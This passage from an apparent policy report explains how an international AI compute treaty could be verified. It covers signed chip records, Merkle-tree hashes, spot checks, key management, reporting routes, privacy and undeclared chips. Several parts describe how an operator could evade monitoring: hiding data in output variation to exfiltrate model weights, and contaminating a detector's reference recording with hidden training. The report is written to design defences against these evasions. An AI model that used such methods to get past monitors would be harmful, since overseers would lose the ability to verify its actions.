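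A report on the software loaded at launch does not show how much work the chip has done since, so approved software would also have to count the work and sign the count every hour. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a more ambitious version, in which chips certify the code and data behind each model, and notes that developers have released a limited form of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests adding up such signed records until they account for a site's whole capacity. If Neptune's cluster has a capacity of 2.4 million chip-hours a day and records for only 2.3 million, inspectors can ask about the other 100,000.

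Chip signatures are weakest against someone with physical access to the chip. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, designers kept overhead low partly by giving up resistance to physical attack. A cloud customer worried about remote intruders may accept that, but under a treaty, the party suspected of cheating owns the building that houses the chips. Hardware flaws are also difficult to fix after manufacture. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing 4 million H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

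A sealed gateway at the site could sign for all the chips instead. Inspectors could open, test and replace it without touching the cluster, but it would also sign any false figures it received. Neptune could use both methods, with chip signatures where the hardware supports them and a gateway signature on each hour's report.

The gateway should not be able to switch chips off, because an intruder could use that ability to stop the cluster as well as spy on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists 20 hardware mechanisms and separates those for monitoring and verification from those for enforcement. A reporting channel needs none of the enforcement mechanisms.

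### One hash for 100,000 records

The gateway can combine each hour's 100,000 records in a Merkle tree instead of sending them all. It hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, is left.

Suppose four records have the hashes 12, 47, 30 and 85. Combining a pair means multiplying the left number by 3, adding the right one and keeping the last two digits.

```
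              24
            /    \
          83      75
         /  \    /  \
       12   47  30   85
```

The site sends only the root, 24. Later an inspector asks for the third record. The site supplies the record with two other hashes, 85 and 83. The inspector hashes the record and gets 30, combines 30 with 85 to get 75, and combines 83 with 75 to get 24. This matches the root, so the record was in the tree. If someone had altered the record so that its hash was 31, the result would have been 27.

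Real trees use 32-byte hashes, such as those from SHA-256. Each level halves the number of hashes, so 100,000 records need 17 levels (2¹⁷ is 131,072). The proof for one record takes 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, plus the 200-byte record. The site sends 32 bytes an hour, or 768 bytes a day. It keeps the records itself, about 175 GB a year, which fits on one ordinary disk.

Merkle trees are well established. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, uses them to protect billions of certificates, according to *Right to History* (2026).

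The main benefit of the hash for Neptune is secrecy, since the full 480 MB would be easy to send. The hash commits the operator to every record without revealing any of them, much as a mailbox commits a fuel factory to its daily figures.

| Question | Can the inspector tell? |
|---|---|
| Was this record in the tree when the site sent the hash? | Yes |
| Has anyone changed the record since? | Yes |
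| Is the figure in it true? | No |
| Does every declared chip have a record? | Only by checking, and only if each chip has a fixed place in the tree |
| Did the site send the same hash to everyone? | Only if the recipients compare what they received |
| Is the cluster close to the limit? | No, so the site must still send its daily totals |

### Checking the records

Inspectors would check the records at random, much as they check a fuel factory's mailbox declarations on surprise visits. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. For Neptune, the records and proofs for these checks would come to about 2.4 MB. The inspectors must choose the records after they receive the hash. They also need a way to recognise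 a false record, because a record that was already false when the site computed the hash still passes the Merkle check.

Cankaya and colleagues propose collecting better evidence where data enter and leave the site. A gateway would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors. If the inspectors challenged a hash, the operator would supply the original prompts and answers to a secure facility, which would repeat the work without showing the inspectors the contents. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on disks costing about €22.5 million, or under 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre.

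The researchers have simulated part of the system in software but have not built the device. It would monitor the results leaving the building rather than the computing itself, and information could still leak. AI answers vary slightly when a computer repeats the same calculation, and an operator could hide information in that variation. In the worst case, an operator could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a 200,000-chip cluster in less than three days.

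### Keys for machines

OPCW staff can check the keys of 137 SIX users by telephone, but nobody can do this for 100,000 chips. Certificates, which are signed statements that a key belongs to a particular machine, reduce the work. The manufacturer could certify each chip's key, and the national authority could certify the gateway's. The international body would then need to confirm only the authority's main key by telephone.

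About 14 chips fail each day, and each replacement has a new key. The event record for each replacement could give the old and new serial numbers and the new key, so that the authority's software could update its list automatically. The gateway could change its own key every three months. It would sign the new key with the old one, and both would remain valid for a week so that no hourly report failed.

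After a theft, the old key cannot be used to certify the new one, because the thief could also use it to certify a key of his own. Two officials would have to approve the replacement with the authority's main key, which they would keep offline. Reports from before the theft would remain usable because the international body would already hold their hashes.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) concludes from Sigstore, a service for signing software, that signatures are useful in practice only if outsiders can establish who holds the keys and monitor the records. The international body could give all its members a log of every key change. Neptune would then notice if a gateway key appeared that it had never issued. A treaty channel would also need a procedure for withdrawing stolen keys, which the paper's prototype lacks.

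States may also distrust the manufacturer, which could keep copies of the chips' keys. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway does not rely on any processor that both sides must trust. It splits the light in its optical fibres so that the operator and the inspectors each receive a copy of the signal and can check the other's equipment.

### Time, gaps and late reports

The operator can set the clocks at its own site, so the international body needs another way to date a report. The body's server could return a signed receipt with the hash and the time, which would prove that the records existed by then. The treaty could define that time as when the report was received, avoiding the ambiguity of "first successful transmission" in the SIX terms.

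The body could publish a new random number every hour and require the site to include it in each record, which would prove that the record was not prepared before the number appeared. If each hour's tree also included the previous hour's root, the operator could not later remove or insert an hour's records without changing every root that followed.

Even if connections worked 99.9 percent of the time, 50 clusters would together miss about 440 hourly reports a year. It makes sense to judge a gap in reporting by how much computation it could hide. At its usual speed, Neptune's cluster performs 0.14 percent of the 10²⁶ limit in an hour and 24 percent in a week. If inspectors asked for an explanation once the gaps added up to 1 percent of the limit, Neptune would reach that threshold after about seven hours of missing reports, and a cluster of a million chips would reach it after about 42 minutes.

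When the connection fails, the site can store its records and send them later, as the IAEA's cameras do. But the operator can rewrite the records until a hash of them has left the building. The site should therefore have a second route for the hash, and a text message or satellite phone call would be a much better backup than a courier. A 32-byte hash is 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so it fits in a text message or can be read out over the phone.

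Someone also has to respond when the server detects a gap or an alarm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests starting with a request for clarification, followed if necessary by a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a pause of the cluster. Arranging a telephone line for such requests may take longer than developing the software. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that an emergency mechanism for AI incidents, which American and Chinese officials had discussed in September, was still not operating in mid-November.

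### New formats and corrections

Every record should carry the version number of its format. When the international body introduces version 2, its server should accept both versions for a fixed period. Otherwise, an authority that updates late will appear to have stopped reporting. The switch from EDNA to EDIS suggests that some authorities would update very late.

A new version of the report format should never change the meaning of an old field. If version 1 gives speed at 16 bits and version 2 gives it at 8 bits, the new figure needs a new field. The site must also keep old records unchanged. Converting them to the new format would change their hashes, and they would no longer match the root.

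For the same reason, the operator can't correct a record by overwriting it. Suppose chip 40,217 reported 55 percent utilisation on 29 January at 14:00, but the correct figure was 40 percent. The site would add a correction to the next tree, naming the chip, the hour and the old value. Inspectors could then see both figures and when the change was made, as they can with Code 10.

Some mistakes affect every chip. If energy readings were 2 percent too low for a day, correcting each record separately would add another 2.4 million records. A single correction could instead list the period, the affected field and the factor to apply.

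### Who could read the data

An analyst who watches for missing reports does not need to know which company is training a model. The access rules could divide the information like this.

| Reader | Information |
|---|---|
| Operator | Everything about its own site |
| National authority | Site details, events and totals for all clusters in the country, and individual records on request |
| International body | Hourly hashes, daily totals and the records it selects for checking |
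| Other states | A yearly list of sites without exact locations, and the inspectors' conclusions |

The international body could log every time someone opened a record and let the national authority see the log for its own sites.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests storing sensitive data such as prompts locally and only briefly, perhaps for just days if inspectors find no discrepancy. A site would need to keep evidence about a month-long training run for longer. It could keep the hourly counts for years, because they are less sensitive and take up little space.

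### Three routes to the international body

The report could pass through the national authority, go directly to the international body, or go to both at once.

| | Through the authority | Directly | To both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | The state reviews everything before it leaves | The company reports without its government | The government sees the report at the same time as the body |
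| Delay | Seconds with software, up to three days if staff review it after a weekend | Seconds | Seconds |
| Tampering | The authority could change figures | The authority cannot change figures, but the operator still can | Comparing the copies reveals a change made after the site signed |
| Responsibility for an error | The state | Unclear | The state, once it confirms the report |

States will probably prefer to report through the authority, because they already do so for chemicals and nuclear material and the authority can correct innocent mistakes. But a weekend's delay would use up a tenth of the time available to detect Neptune's run, and a cluster of a million chips could complete such a run within that weekend.

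Direct reporting is faster and keeps a dishonest authority from changing the data in transit. The IAEA's cameras already send their pictures this way, but the pictures are not statements by the state. If a company's server sent a false compute report, its government could say it had never approved the figures.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives another reason to involve governments. A host government can reasonably be expected to notice violations on its territory before an international body does, so its failure to report one may suggest that it was complicit. If reports bypassed the government, it could more easily claim ignorance.

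Sending everything to both at once means the state cannot review the data first, and a second copy of sensitive totals goes abroad before anyone has checked them. To reduce both problems, the site could send the hash to both immediately but the readable totals only to the authority, which would have a day, weekends included, to check and forward them. If the tree included the totals, the authority could not change them without breaking the match with the hash, but it could add a correction that everyone would see.

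This is probably the best compromise for clusters that need weeks to reach the limit. For the largest clusters, the totals would also have to be sent directly. No route helps if the government orders the operator to falsify the records before the gateway hashes them.

### A central map and business secrets

A register of large clusters would put their locations, power supplies and connections in one place, which would be useful to thieves, saboteurs and military planners. To reduce this risk, each authority could keep the exact locations and plans of its sites and give the international body only a site code and region until an inspection, much as states may keep sensitive nuclear designs at home. The body would then be unable to compare declarations with satellite images itself. Intelligence agencies probably know where most of the largest sites are, so the precaution would protect smaller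 sites more.

Governments can increasingly obtain information about customers without a compute channel. The American rule of November 2026 requires data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries to identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A compute channel should not include these names in an hourly report if a yearly record would be enough.

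Hashing may not hide a record's contents if they are easy to guess. If an inspector knows everything in a record except the utilisation, and the site reports this in whole percent, there are only 101 possibilities. The inspector can hash all of them and look for a match. Each Merkle proof contains the hash of a neighbouring record, so a check on one chip could reveal another's activity.

Cankaya and colleagues analysed the same problem for AI answers. They assumed a language model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a specialised computer that tries 200 trillion hashes a second. In a month, the computer could guess any meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens, so they recommend hashing at least ten tokens at a time.

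The site can protect compute records more simply by adding a secret 16-byte random number to each one before hashing it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses this method to hide committed data. Guessing the number would take far longer than the age of the universe. The daily totals remain exposed because inspectors need to read them.

### False sensor data

An operator who can't tamper with the probe may still be able to deceive the software that analyses its readings. Kimpson's detector learns from a reference recording of declared work, which inspectors have to make on the operator's own chips. If they leave out a permitted activity, they soon notice because the detector raises alarms. When the recording included neither idling nor reading prompts, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle.

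Secret training during the recording is more dangerous. The detector's alarm level came from 340 five-second windows, a little over 28 minutes. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, the detector no longer picked up one of the hidden training runs. It raised no extra false alarms, so nothing seemed wrong.

Kimpson recommends supervising the recording, spreading it over several days and regularly running known training jobs to see whether the detector reacts. These test jobs have to resemble the hidden work that inspectors fear. After the 90 seconds of contamination, the detector still caught more than 99 percent of undisguised training, so a test using only undisguised jobs would have wrongly suggested that it was working properly. Kimpson showed how these failures happen but did not test the full set of remedies against an operator who adapts to them.

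### Undeclared chips

Even the best reporting channel cannot reveal a cluster that no state declares. Electricity use is only a rough guide to finding one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. It adds that the size of the load does not show whether a site runs AI, and that the distinctive network traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

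At 1.2 kW per chip, a 10 MW site can power about 8,300 chips, which would take nearly a year to reach 10²⁶ operations. Twelve such sites working together would match Neptune's cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers tracking chips more promising than searching for buildings, partly because many sites can share one training run and few companies make the chips. It suggests inspectors could start by counting the chips at declared sites and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

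Sales records and declarations can show where chips first arrived, but the owners may move them later. In 2026, Singapore and Malaysia said they were investigating whether servers or chips routed through Malaysia had gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations or the rules, The Korea Times reported.

The American Chip Security Act would require location checks and oblige manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress still has to pass. Location checks would presumably miss older chips that don't support them and chips kept offline, so inspectors would have to find those through sales records, informants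 or site visits.
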